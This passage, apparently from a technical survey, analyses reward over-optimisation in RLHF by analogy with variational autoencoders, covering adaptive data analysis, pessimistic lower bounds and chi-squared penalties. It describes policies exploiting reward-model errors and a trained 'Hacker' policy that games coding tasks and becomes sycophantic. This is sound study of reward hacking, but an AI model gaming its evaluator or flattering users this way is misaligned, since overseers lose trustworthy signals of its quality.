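Preference training has no such common function. A policy update raises the regularised learned reward but doesn't change the reward model's prediction loss on the old comparisons. A reward model update lowers that loss but can raise or lower the current policy's learned reward. Neither objective includes the average true reward, so it can fall while both networks steadily improve on their own objectives.

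An optimiser can raise the ELBO without improving the log-likelihood, by shrinking the KL gap. It can also raise the learned reward without improving the true reward, by increasing the average error. So the ELBO falls if the generative model changes in ways the inference network can't match, but a policy's score rises if it moves towards responses the reward model overrates. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it is no larger for a move towards overrated responses than for an equally large move towards good ones.

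An inference network can also catch up much more easily than a reward model. The current generative model defines the posterior, so computing the gradient that brings q closer to it takes only more computation. A reward model needs new judgements of the policy's new responses, which are slow and expensive to collect if they come from people.

### When the inference network lags

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when the inference network falls behind. It focuses on posterior collapse, a failure in which the generative model ignores the latent variable z. The true posterior and q then both equal the prior for every data point. Collapse is common when the generative model is a strong autoregressive network, which predicts each word from the words before it and can therefore model text fairly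 well without z.

In their explanation, z and x are almost independent at the start of training. The likelihood term pushes the generative model to use z. As it does, its posterior moves away from the prior while q is still close to the prior, so a KL gap opens. The generative model can close that gap by ignoring z again.

In the earlier example with two causes, if q is stuck at the prior, the model that ignores the cause has a higher ELBO (−0.799) than the model that uses it (−0.916), although its log-likelihood is lower. Training on the ELBO therefore favours the worse model. If the inference network is first optimised for the model that uses the cause, giving q = 0.8, that model's ELBO rises to −0.693 and training favours it instead.

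He et al. looked for this pattern in a small autoencoder with a one-dimensional latent variable, trained on synthetic sequences. They tracked the means of the true posterior and of q for 500 data points. At first, the posterior means spread out while the means of q stayed near zero. Later, the posterior means returned to zero.

To fix this, they updated the inference network repeatedly before each update of the generative model, until the ELBO stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 updates. They returned to ordinary training once the mutual information between z and x under q stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. On a dataset of Yahoo text, the average KL divergence of q from the prior, which is zero after a collapse, rose from 0.0 to 5.6 nats, so the latent variable was in use again. The negative log-likelihood on held-out text, where lower is better, improved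 from 329.0 to 328.2 on Yahoo and from 358.3 to 356.9 on Yelp reviews. A language model with no latent variable scored 328.0 and 358.1, so the latent variable brought only a small gain on Yelp and none on Yahoo. Training took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long.

Letting the inference network catch up only partway with the model gave some of the benefit. In single runs on Yelp, the KL was 1.1 with ten inference updates per model update and 3.6 with thirty.

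Lag may not fully explain collapse. An older method that He and colleagues also ran, which refines q separately for each data point, still collapsed on both text datasets unless they phased in the KL term gradually. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away*, avoided collapse without extra updates. They normalised the inference network's output means so that each latent dimension's mean has a fixed variance γ² across the dataset. With n dimensions, the average KL from the prior is then at least nγ²/2, or 4 nats for 32 dimensions and γ = 0.5, so q cannot return to the prior for every data point. Training took almost the same time as for an ordinary autoencoder. They report that their method also reduced the lag on synthetic data like that of He and colleagues, so their result is compatible with the lag explanation.

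Whatever its exact cause, collapse can leave someone with a worse autoencoder than necessary, but the ELBO is still a valid lower bound on that model's likelihood. In the example, the stuck q made the better model's ELBO a bad guide for training without making the bound false.

### Fixed, lagging and actively searched reward models

A fixed reward model can fail even with unlimited training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly. With unlimited preference data from the starting policy, training finds the best available approximation for that policy's responses, but after the policy has changed, a different approximation would generally be better. The paper concludes that the whole process is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it may not converge to the optimal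 policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited reinforcement learning. It interprets over-optimisation as a case of covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between fitting a model and using it.

Suppose the true reward of an answer depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and equals 4x − x². It is 3 at 100 words, peaks at 4 at 200 words, and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent straight lines. If the starting policy writes answers of about 100 words, the best line is roughly r̂ = 2x + 1, with the zero point set so that the two rewards agree at 100 words. More data from the starting policy would not change this line. It overestimates the true reward by (x − 1)², which is negligible for the answers in the data but reaches 9 at 400 words.

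The table below compares three reward models when the policy changes the length of its answers each round by half the slope of the reward model's line. The model in the first column stays fixed. The developers refit the line every round in the other two, using the previous round's answers in the second column and the current answers in the third. Each entry gives the length in words, with the true reward in brackets.

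| Round | Fixed | One round late | Up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (3) | 100 (3) | 100 (3) |
| 1 | 200 (4) | 200 (4) | 200 (4) |
| 2 | 300 (3) | 300 (3) | 200 (4) |
| 3 | 400 (0) | 300 (3) | 200 (4) |
| 4 | 500 (−5) | 200 (4) | 200 (4) |
| 5 | 600 (−12) | 100 (3) | 200 (4) |
| 6 | 700 (−21) | 100 (3) | 200 (4) |

With the fixed line, the learned reward rises by 2 every round, while the true reward improves once and then collapses. With the late line, the policy overshoots, turns back too late, and repeats the same six rounds forever. It makes no lasting progress, even though the reward model fits its latest data as well as a line can and the policy always moves in the direction that increases its current learned reward. Smaller policy steps would let the late reward model keep up, but would only delay the failure of the fixed one. A KL penalty would stop the policy at some length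 even with the fixed line, but that length depends on β and the slope of the line, not on where the true reward peaks.

The error is positive here only because the true reward curves downwards. If the true reward curved upwards, the line would lie below it and the old reward model would underestimate it. An out-of-date reward model can therefore be wrong in either direction, unlike an out-of-date inference network, which always makes the ELBO too low.

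A policy can also be trained to look for a reward model's errors. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train such a policy, the Hacker, against a frozen reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learns to use the reward model's internal representations to recognise exploitative responses, and later training gives less reward to responses that the Auditor flags. They found that a Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although its training did not directly reward sycophancy. If this holds more widely, a successful search for exploits in one area can also produce exploits in areas outside the search.

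Ordinary RLHF lies between the straight-line example and the Hacker. Developers train the policy to find high scores rather than errors, but errors are one source of high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, lists repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the results. It compares the problem to adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst chooses each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Statisticians have worked out in detail how choosing questions this way affects statistical guarantees.

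### Three meanings of "usually below the true reward"

Suppose a developer subtracts a margin m from the learned reward and claims that the result is below the true reward with 95% probability, where the probability is over the random choice of preference data. This claim could mean two different things.

On the weaker reading, the claim is that for any one response y chosen before collecting the data, r̂(y) − m ≤ r*(y) in 95% of possible datasets. On the stronger reading, the claim is a uniform guarantee that in 95% of possible datasets, the inequality holds for every y at once. With a million possible responses, the weaker claim is compatible with a typical dataset in which 50,000 responses are overrated even after subtracting m, and an optimiser that looks for the highest score will tend to pick one of them. Under the uniform guarantee, 95% of datasets contain no such response.

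A developer might instead guarantee that r̂ − m is no higher than r* on average over responses from a stated distribution. This is closest to what a test of the reward model measures. The guarantee holds for a policy that produces responses from that distribution but can fail completely for any other, as in Fluri and colleagues' example of harmful answers in an odd style.

The ELBO's guarantee is uniform and has no 5% exception, so it holds however the optimiser reached its current setting.

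### How reuse defeats a guarantee

The same distinction matters when analysts reuse a holdout set, the data set aside to test a model. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that the average of any fixed function over a random sample is very likely to be close to its true mean. This no longer holds if the analyst chooses the function after learning something about the sample, and even one round of such choices can break it. The paper gives the example of Kaggle's data analysis competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models to a fixed test set. When the models are finally scored on unused data, entrants often turn out to have overfitted the reused set.

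An extreme example uses 1,000 holdout points whose labels are coin flips, so every classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. An analyst makes 250 classifiers that guess at random on every possible point, and measures each one's accuracy on the holdout set. She reverses all the guesses of any classifier that scores below 50%. She then combines the 250 classifiers by majority vote, breaking ties at random, and measures the vote's accuracy on the same 1,000 points.

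For one classifier, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones is a sum of 1,000 random terms, each +1 or −1, so it is close to normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √1,000 ≈ 31.6. Reversing the guesses of classifiers that score below 50% replaces this difference with its absolute value, which averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, or about 25.2. Each classifier's measured accuracy is then about 51.3% on average, only 1.3 points above chance.

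Now take one holdout point and count the votes. Each classifier contributes an average lead of 0.0252 votes for the right label, so the 250 together contribute 6.3. The standard deviation of the lead is √250 ≈ 15.8. The vote is therefore right with the probability that a standard normal variable lies below 6.3/15.8 ≈ 0.40, which is 65.5%. For k classifiers and n points, the general formula is

measured accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

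where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. On new points, whose labels are new coin flips, the vote is right 50% of the time.

This construction first appeared in *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, as an attack on competition leaderboards. That version discards the bad classifiers instead of reversing them, which leaves about 125 classifiers and gives a measured accuracy of 61%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) shows that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). With the reversing version, the gain is about √(k/n)/π when k is much smaller than n, so doubling it takes four times as many classifiers.

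Hoeffding's inequality shows which guarantees fail under the vote. For one fixed classifier, the probability that measured and true accuracy differ by τ or more is at most 2exp(−2τ²n). If a guarantee has to cover several classifiers at once, a union bound multiplies this bound by the number of classifiers. With n = 1,000 and a 95% guarantee, the margins are as follows.

| What the guarantee covers | Margin (percentage points) |
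|---|---|
| One classifier chosen in advance | 4.3 |
| All 250 original classifiers | 6.8 |
| Every vote that the analyst could have formed | 29.7 |

The measured accuracy of the vote is 15.5 points too high, well outside the first two margins. Both margins were calculated correctly, but neither applies to the vote, because the analyst did not choose it in advance and it is not one of the original 250 classifiers. A guarantee that measured and true accuracy agree on average for a random classifier does not apply either, because the vote is not random. The only margin that does apply covers all 2²⁵⁰ ways of reversing or keeping the classifiers. It is so wide that from a measured accuracy of 65.5%, the analyst can conclude only that the true accuracy is above 35.8%.

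The problem also appears under more realistic conditions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training points, 10,000 holdout points and 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout accuracy was too high because the analyst had already used the holdout set to check the attributes.

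In RLHF, the policy corresponds to the analyst and the learned reward to the measured accuracy. But measured accuracy is right on average for any classifier chosen in advance, whereas a learned reward may be wrong for a response even without any optimisation.

### Whether the remedies carry over to RLHF

One remedy is to use new data for every question, but then m questions divide the data into m parts. In their two papers, Dwork and colleagues give remedies that need less data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one data point barely alters the probability of any output. Dwork and colleagues prove that if an analyst sees the data only through such an algorithm, the functions she chooses will have sample averages close to their true means. In practice, the algorithm adds noise to each answer. For a given accuracy, the amount of data needed then grows roughly with the square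 root of the number of questions, rather than linearly as it does with exact answers.

Their holdout paper applies this idea in a procedure called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks about a model, Thresholdout compares the model's results on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If not, it returns a noisy answer. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points.

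Another remedy limits how much the analyst learns. If she has received k bits of information about the holdout set, she can have arrived at no more than 2^k different questions, so the failure probability is at most 2^k times that of a single question chosen in advance, as Dwork and colleagues explain. For 1,000 labels, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, this bound allows 23 bits. The analyst with the 250 classifiers received 250 bits, one for each decision to reverse or keep a classifier. A policy in training receives a numerical score for every response, so a run with 100,000 responses and 16 bits per score delivers up to 1.6 million bits.

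Differential privacy copes better with large amounts of information. If developers trained the reward model with a differentially private algorithm, the protection would extend to everything the policy later did with the scores, because further processing of a private output cannot weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee concerns averages over the distribution that the preference data came from. It could keep a test of the reward model reliable after many rounds of tuning, but would not make the model accurate on responses unlike those in the data, which are the ones the policy moves towards. In the straight-line example, the fixed reward model failed even though the developers had unlimited data and nothing to overfit.

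### Calibration given the search history

Instead of protecting the data, one can ask what the errors must be like for a guarantee to survive adaptive search. Afrin and Shihab answer this for their limit of √(2v log K) on the overstatement of the best of K responses. Let ε_k be the error on the kth response that the search proposes, after removing any constant offset for the prompt, and let H_{k−1} be everything that the search has seen before proposing it, including all earlier scores. The limit still holds if, for every k and every number λ,

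E[exp(λε_k) | H_{k−1}] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

Averaging both sides over all possible histories gives the same inequality without the condition on H_{k−1}, which is all the original proof needs. The original regret bound carries over in the same way.

The condition is strong because it requires the expected error given the history to be exactly zero. For small λ, the left side is about 1 + λE[ε_k | H_{k−1}], while the right side exceeds 1 only by a term in λ². Since λ can be positive or negative, any nonzero expected error would violate the inequality for some small λ. Even someone who had seen every earlier response and score, and knew how the search worked, could not predict whether the evaluator would overrate or underrate the next response.

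Suppose answers can have or lack 100 small stylistic features, none of which affects the true reward. Having a feature shifts the learned reward by 0.1 in one direction, lacking it shifts the reward by 0.1 in the other, and random answers have each feature half the time. The total error then has mean 0 and variance 1, and it satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with v = 1. For 101 random answers of equal true quality, the expected overstatement is at most √(2 log 101) ≈ 3.04.

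Suppose a simple search replaces random sampling. It starts with one random answer, changes one feature at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. After the same number of scores, 101, all 100 features are at their overrated setting and the error is 10, more than three times the limit. Random sampling would need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, answers to have a good chance of finding that one. Both methods use the same evaluator, whose errors are small and balanced on random answers. But once the search has kept the changes that raised the score, its next proposal is likely to have a positive error, so the condition fails. The majority vote worked in the same way, by adding up 250 advantages that were each too small to notice.

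The condition is plausible if each proposal gets a fresh judgement whose error is independent of earlier errors, for instance from a new annotator with no systematic preferences. The search then has no pattern of errors to exploit. A fixed reward model, by contrast, makes the same error every time it scores the same response, and similar errors on similar responses. Earlier scores therefore carry information about later errors, and a policy gradient method uses those scores to decide which responses to make more likely.

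A union bound over every response the search could produce would avoid the condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the limit becomes about 46.5 standard deviations of the error. This bound is crude because similar responses have similar errors and most token sequences are gibberish, but a useful uniform guarantee would have to exploit that structure.

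Afrin and Shihab limit their result to a finite search where there is reason to believe the condition holds. They say it does not cover training in which the policy and evaluator fully evolve together, because the condition can fail there. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses may correct the errors the policy has already found. But the policy then continues from where those errors led it, and its next updates depend on the new model's scores, so the direction of the next errors can still be predictable from the history.

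## When a pessimistic reward estimate is a lower bound

A pessimistic reward lowers the score of responses about which the preference data contain little evidence. Developers use it to keep the policy away from the reward model's errors, whereas retraining corrects errors after the policy has found them. Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the reverse of standard practice in online learning, where an agent overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried so that it will try them and get data. An offline agent cannot discover that an estimate is too high, so it should underestimate instead.

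### A margin for every response

Give each response y a margin Γ(y), and suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ over the preference data, |r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ Γ(y) for all responses at once. This is a uniform guarantee, so it also covers the responses that an optimiser seeks out. The lower confidence bound (LCB) is r̂ − Γ. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average LCB, and let π be any other policy. Whenever the margins hold,

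E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] ≥ E_π[r̂ − Γ] ≥ E_π[r*] − 2E_π[Γ].

The first step uses r̂ − Γ ≤ r*, the second holds because π̂ maximises the average LCB, and the third uses r̂ ≥ r* − Γ. So the true reward of π̂ is at least its pessimistic value, and at most 2E_π[Γ] below the true reward of π.

A policy π̂ that maximises r̂ can fall short of a comparison policy π by up to E_π[Γ] + E_π̂[Γ]. The second term is the average margin under π̂, which may be very large. Pessimism changes the bound to 2E_π[Γ], so the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover π. The argument also works with a KL penalty if we compare both policies on true reward minus the penalty.

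Subtracting these margins also makes the RLHF objective a lower bound, like the ELBO. With β = 1, the objective using r̂ was a lower bound on the true log-probability of optimality only if the average error E_π[ε] was no larger than KL(π ‖ π_true). When r̂ − Γ replaces r̂, the average error is never positive, so this condition holds for every policy.

A lower bound is easy to get. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, r̂ − 10 never exceeds r*, but subtracting 10 from every score doesn't change the policy. A useful bound has to subtract more from the scores of responses whose scores are less certain.

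Take two responses, A and B. The last column shows B again with a margin that is too small.

| | A | B | B, margin misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward r̂ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin Γ | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| LCB | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| True reward r* | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Maximising the learned reward picks B, whose true reward is 1.3 below its learned reward and 0.25 below A's true reward. With the correct margins, maximising the LCB picks A, whose true reward of 0.95 is above its LCB of 0.9. If the developer misjudges B's margin as 0.3, maximising the LCB picks B, whose LCB is 1.0 above its true reward. The regret guarantee also fails, because the loss of 0.25 relative to A exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

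The loss can be large even when the guarantee holds. If B's true reward were 3, its error of −1 would be within the margin of 1.5, and the LCB would still pick A. The loss relative to B would be 2.05, which is within the theorem's bound of 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove the result for multi-step decisions in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin at each one. Its regret is at most twice the sum of the margins that the best policy would encounter. They attribute the failure of plain maximisation to "spurious correlation", which amounts to the optimiser's curse, since the same dataset determines both the errors and the policy.

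Suppose a dataset covers responses unequally. One response is truly worth 0.5 and has 400 noisy ratings, while 50 others are worth 0 and have one rating each, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 50 single ratings averages about 2.25, so maximising the estimate almost always picks a worthless response. A lower confidence bound (LCB) subtracts a margin from each estimate. If the margin is 3.3 standard errors, it is 3.3 for a response with one rating and 0.165 for the response with 400, and all 51 estimates are within their margins of the true values with 95% probability. When they are, no worthless response has an LCB above 0 and the good one has an LCB of at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.165 = 0.17, so maximising the LCB picks the good response.

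The same rule would almost always ignore one of the 50 if it were truly worth 2. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a class of linear problems, no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the size of the problem.

### Margins from human comparisons

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which makes valid margins harder to construct. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do it by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features φ(y), such as the output of a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. They estimate the weights by maximum likelihood and prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true weights lie in a certain ellipsoid around the estimate. The pessimistic value of a response is the lowest that any weights in the ellipsoid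 give it. For a single prompt, this means subtracting the margin

Γ(y) = f √[(φ(y) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ(y) − v)].

Here f sets the size of the ellipsoid, λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible, and Σ records how the features differed within the compared pairs. The margin is small if y differs from the reference vector v in the same ways that many of the compared pairs differed.

The reference vector v addresses the constant that comparisons can't identify. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, because both responses have it. With v = 0, the margin for either response grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v set to the second response's features, the margin for the first stays finite, because the bound is now only on how much better the first response is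 than the second. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. A pessimistic reward learned from comparisons is therefore a lower bound on the improvement over some reference response, so a developer who wants to know whether the result is good in absolute terms needs to know how good the reference is.

The linear model also makes it possible to cover a very large number of responses. All errors come from the same d weights, so if the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the margins are valid for every response at once. When d is small, these margins are narrower than those from a union bound. If the estimation errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval for one response chosen in advance extends 1.96 standard errors each way, whereas intervals that cover every possible response extend 4.3 standard errors for d = 10 and 65 for d = 4,096, a common width for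 a language model's final layer.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the narrower kind. Their method also estimates how reliable each annotator is, computes a confidence interval for each response's reward, and changes best-of-N sampling to keep the response with the highest lower limit. They prove that expected regret falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. But each interval is valid only for a response chosen in advance. With 100 candidates, 95% intervals and independent errors, there is a 92% chance that at least one lower limit is above its response's true reward. The errors in a linear model are correlated, so the actual figure would differ, but selecting the highest lower limit still favours limits that are too high.

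Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is uniform, but a developer cannot use it to calculate how much to subtract, because the formula for f contains an unspecified constant. The margin f also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Raising the limit on that range from 1 to 5, in their units, multiplies the main term of the margin by about 30. This happens because annotators almost always choose a response that is far better than the other, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) extends the approach to decisions made over several steps, where valid margins are even harder to find because errors in the learned reward carry over into planning.

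All these margins measure uncertainty only under the assumption that the model class is correct. The earlier reward model fitted a straight line to a true reward that peaks at 200 words. With unlimited comparisons of answers about 100 words long, the margin around the line shrinks to zero everywhere, including at 400 words, where the line is too high by 9. The theory also assumes that annotators choose according to the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. If they consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more data shrinks the margins but doesn't remove the bias. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network, and point to heuristics such as the KL penalty.

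Under these assumptions, pessimism can greatly reduce regret. They construct a case with four responses in which maximising the plain estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1 however large the number of comparisons n is, while the regret of the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### The entropic form

A standard reward model outputs one number and gives no indication of its uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start instead from a distribution p over the possible rewards of each response, which could come from an ensemble of reward models. They propose optimising

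r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β). Developers already subtracted some multiple of an ensemble's variance from its mean, and here that multiple is 1/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues note that the β in this formula need not equal the one in the KL penalty, but they set the two equal for simplicity.

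For other distributions, the normal formula is only an approximation. If eight of ten ensemble members give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Exact r̃ | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | No lower limit |

As β grows, r̃ approaches the ensemble's mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest member's score. Averaging an ensemble and taking its minimum are therefore two extremes of the same rule. At small β, the normal formula falls below every member's score.

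By Jensen's inequality, r̃ is never above the mean of p, but it can still be above the true reward. If p is normal and correct and σ = β, the true reward is below r̃ in 31% of cases. If σ is a tenth of β, this rises to 48%, because r̃ is then almost equal to the mean. Subtracting a further β log(1/δ) from r̃ gives a proper lower confidence bound. Since exp((r̃ − r)/β) averages exactly 1 under p, Markov's inequality implies that the true reward is below this bound with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the extra margin is 3.0β. To cover K responses at once, δ becomes δ/K, so the margin grows with log K.

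Hahami and colleagues also derive the effective reward that follows directly from the ELBO analogy. Korbak and colleagues defined the probability that a response is optimal as exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, averaging that probability over p gives an effective reward of β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which equals μ + σ²/(2β) when p is normal. This raises the score of uncertain responses, so treating RLHF as inference leads to optimism, and pessimism needs a separate justification.

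### Inexact minimisation makes the estimate too high

The justification that Hahami and colleagues give is an imagined adversary, who replaces p with a worse distribution Q but pays a KL cost for moving away from p:

r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)}.

The best choice for the adversary, Q*, multiplies p by exp(−r/β) and rescales. For any other Q, the expression in braces exceeds r̃ by exactly β KL(Q ‖ Q*). Set this beside the identity for the ELBO:

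log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

r̃ = E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) − β KL(Q ‖ Q*)

An adversary that has not found the best Q gives a value above its target, unlike an inference network that has not found the best q, whose value is below its target. Here are some choices of Q for the ensemble above, with β = 1.

| Q's probability of the low reward | Value found | Excess over r̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change from p) | 1.40 | 0.97 |
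| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 0.83 (the minimum) | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Every mistake the adversary makes leaves the estimate too high, and an adversary that does nothing returns the plain mean. A developer who stops training the adversary early may therefore lose the pessimism without noticing, whereas stopping variational training early still leaves a valid bound on the likelihood.

With an ensemble, a developer can compute the exponential average over the members directly, without searching for Q. But the members are a sample from p, so the estimate is too high on average, again by Jensen's inequality. Suppose p gives probability 0.8 to a reward of 2 and 0.2 to a reward of −1, and the developer draws five members independently. In 33% of ensembles, no member gives the low reward and the estimate is 2. Over all ensembles, the estimate averages 0.77, while the exact value is 0.43.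 The minimum of a finite ensemble is also too high on average, because some ensembles miss the low reward.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula for small ensembles. It is right on average if p is normal, but with five members the relative error of the variance estimate is about 71%, so an optimiser will tend to find responses on which the members happen to agree. Errors that all members share also do not show up in the variance.

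### Pessimism about whole policies

One can also lower a policy's estimated value according to how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, instead of estimating a margin for each response. The KL penalty looks like this kind of pessimism, but whether it gives a lower bound depends on the tails of the reward error.

Suppose the errors average zero under the reference policy and are sub-Gaussian there with variance parameter v. The fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative, which also proves the ELBO bound, gives E_π[ε]/β ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(ε/β)] for every policy π. The last term is at most v/2β², so

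E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − v/2β.

The ordinary RLHF objective minus a constant is then a lower bound on the policy's true reward. The bound holds for all policies at once, including those that training produces.

In the earlier Gaussian example, where the evaluator's errors were independent of the true reward, v = 1. For the trained policy, the lower bound is 0.5/β and the true reward is 1/β. In the variant where the evaluator overrated poor responses, v = 4, the bound is −1/β and the true reward is −0.5/β. The learned reward and the KL are the same in both cases, but knowing v would distinguish them. In the second case, the bound is below the untrained policy's true reward of 0, so it gives no reason to train. Estimating v requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's responses, and the sample may miss the rare large errors that matter most.

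If the errors are not sub-Gaussian, the KL penalty can be far too small. Suppose the learned reward is exact except for one response, which has probability one in a million under the reference policy and a score that is 100 too high. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.1. A policy that gives this response a probability of 1% can have an average error of 1.0 with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference policy.

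Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure for this reason, and use the χ² divergence instead. It equals C_π − 1, where C_π is the coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π. This coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 100 for a policy that picks evenly from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

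E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − √C_π × ε_rms,

where ε_rms is the root-mean-square reward error under the reference policy. For the policy that exploits the rare response, C_π is about 101, so the margin is 1.005, just enough to cover the error of 1.0. Unlike the KL version, this bound needs no assumption about the tails of the error beyond a finite mean square.

Under a χ² penalty, a response's probability also grows only linearly with its learned reward, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. Their method, χPO, combines the two penalties by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match a comparison policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. For methods without pessimism, it typically depends on the largest coefficient of any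 policy under consideration, so one badly covered policy is enough to make the guarantee useless.

Their proof assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that if the preferences don't come from a reward, for instance if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the comparison policy's coverage.

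Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same idea to choosing among sampled responses. They prove that coverage limits every method that has access only to the learned reward and the reference policy. Each such method will, in some cases, lose at least √C × ε_rms / 4 relative to a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C. With C = 100 and ε_rms = 0.1, the loss is at least 0.25, and more computation cannot remove it.

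Best-of-N sampling has a coverage coefficient of about N/2, so without any assumption about the tails of the reward errors, the amount by which the learned reward overstates the true reward could grow like √N. For N = 1,000 and ε_rms = 0.1, the upper limit is 2.2, compared with 0.37 if the errors are sub-Gaussian with the same variance. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse in some cases as N grows. Their alternative accepts or rejects sampled responses to approximate the χ²-penalised policy. Drawing more samples improves the approximation, while a separate parameter controls how strongly the method optimises the learned reward.

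Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in the reward model's internal representation instead of in probabilities. They penalise responses that are far from the starting model's, using a formula much like the square of the linear margin above, and claim that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within that representation. Such a penalty could lower the scores of responses that are unusual in ways the representation records, but it would not correct the score of an ordinary-looking response that the reward model overrates.

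The guarantee for χPO applies only if the reference policy produced the preference data. This condition often fails because developers train small models on responses from larger proprietary ones. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) avoids the requirement with a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly conservative version of DPO. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after correcting for the arbitrary constant and rescaling, so a response becomes likely only if all the policies support it.

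Barla and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting estimate is a lower bound on how much better a response is than the average response in the data, simultaneously for every prompt and response. However, the proof covers only the tabular case, in which there are finitely many responses and nothing learned about one carries over to another. It also requires L, the number of policies, to be at least 3.5 × log(|X||A|²/δ), for |X| prompts and |A| responses. For one prompt and δ = 0.05, that means 59 policies if there are 1,000 responses, and about 7,600 if the responses are all sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In their experiments on language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, two or three policies were enough to prevent over-optimisation, which the theorem does not explain. They describe a guarantee that covers general policy classes and also works with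 an unknown data distribution as the most important open question.

### Pessimism in a safety case

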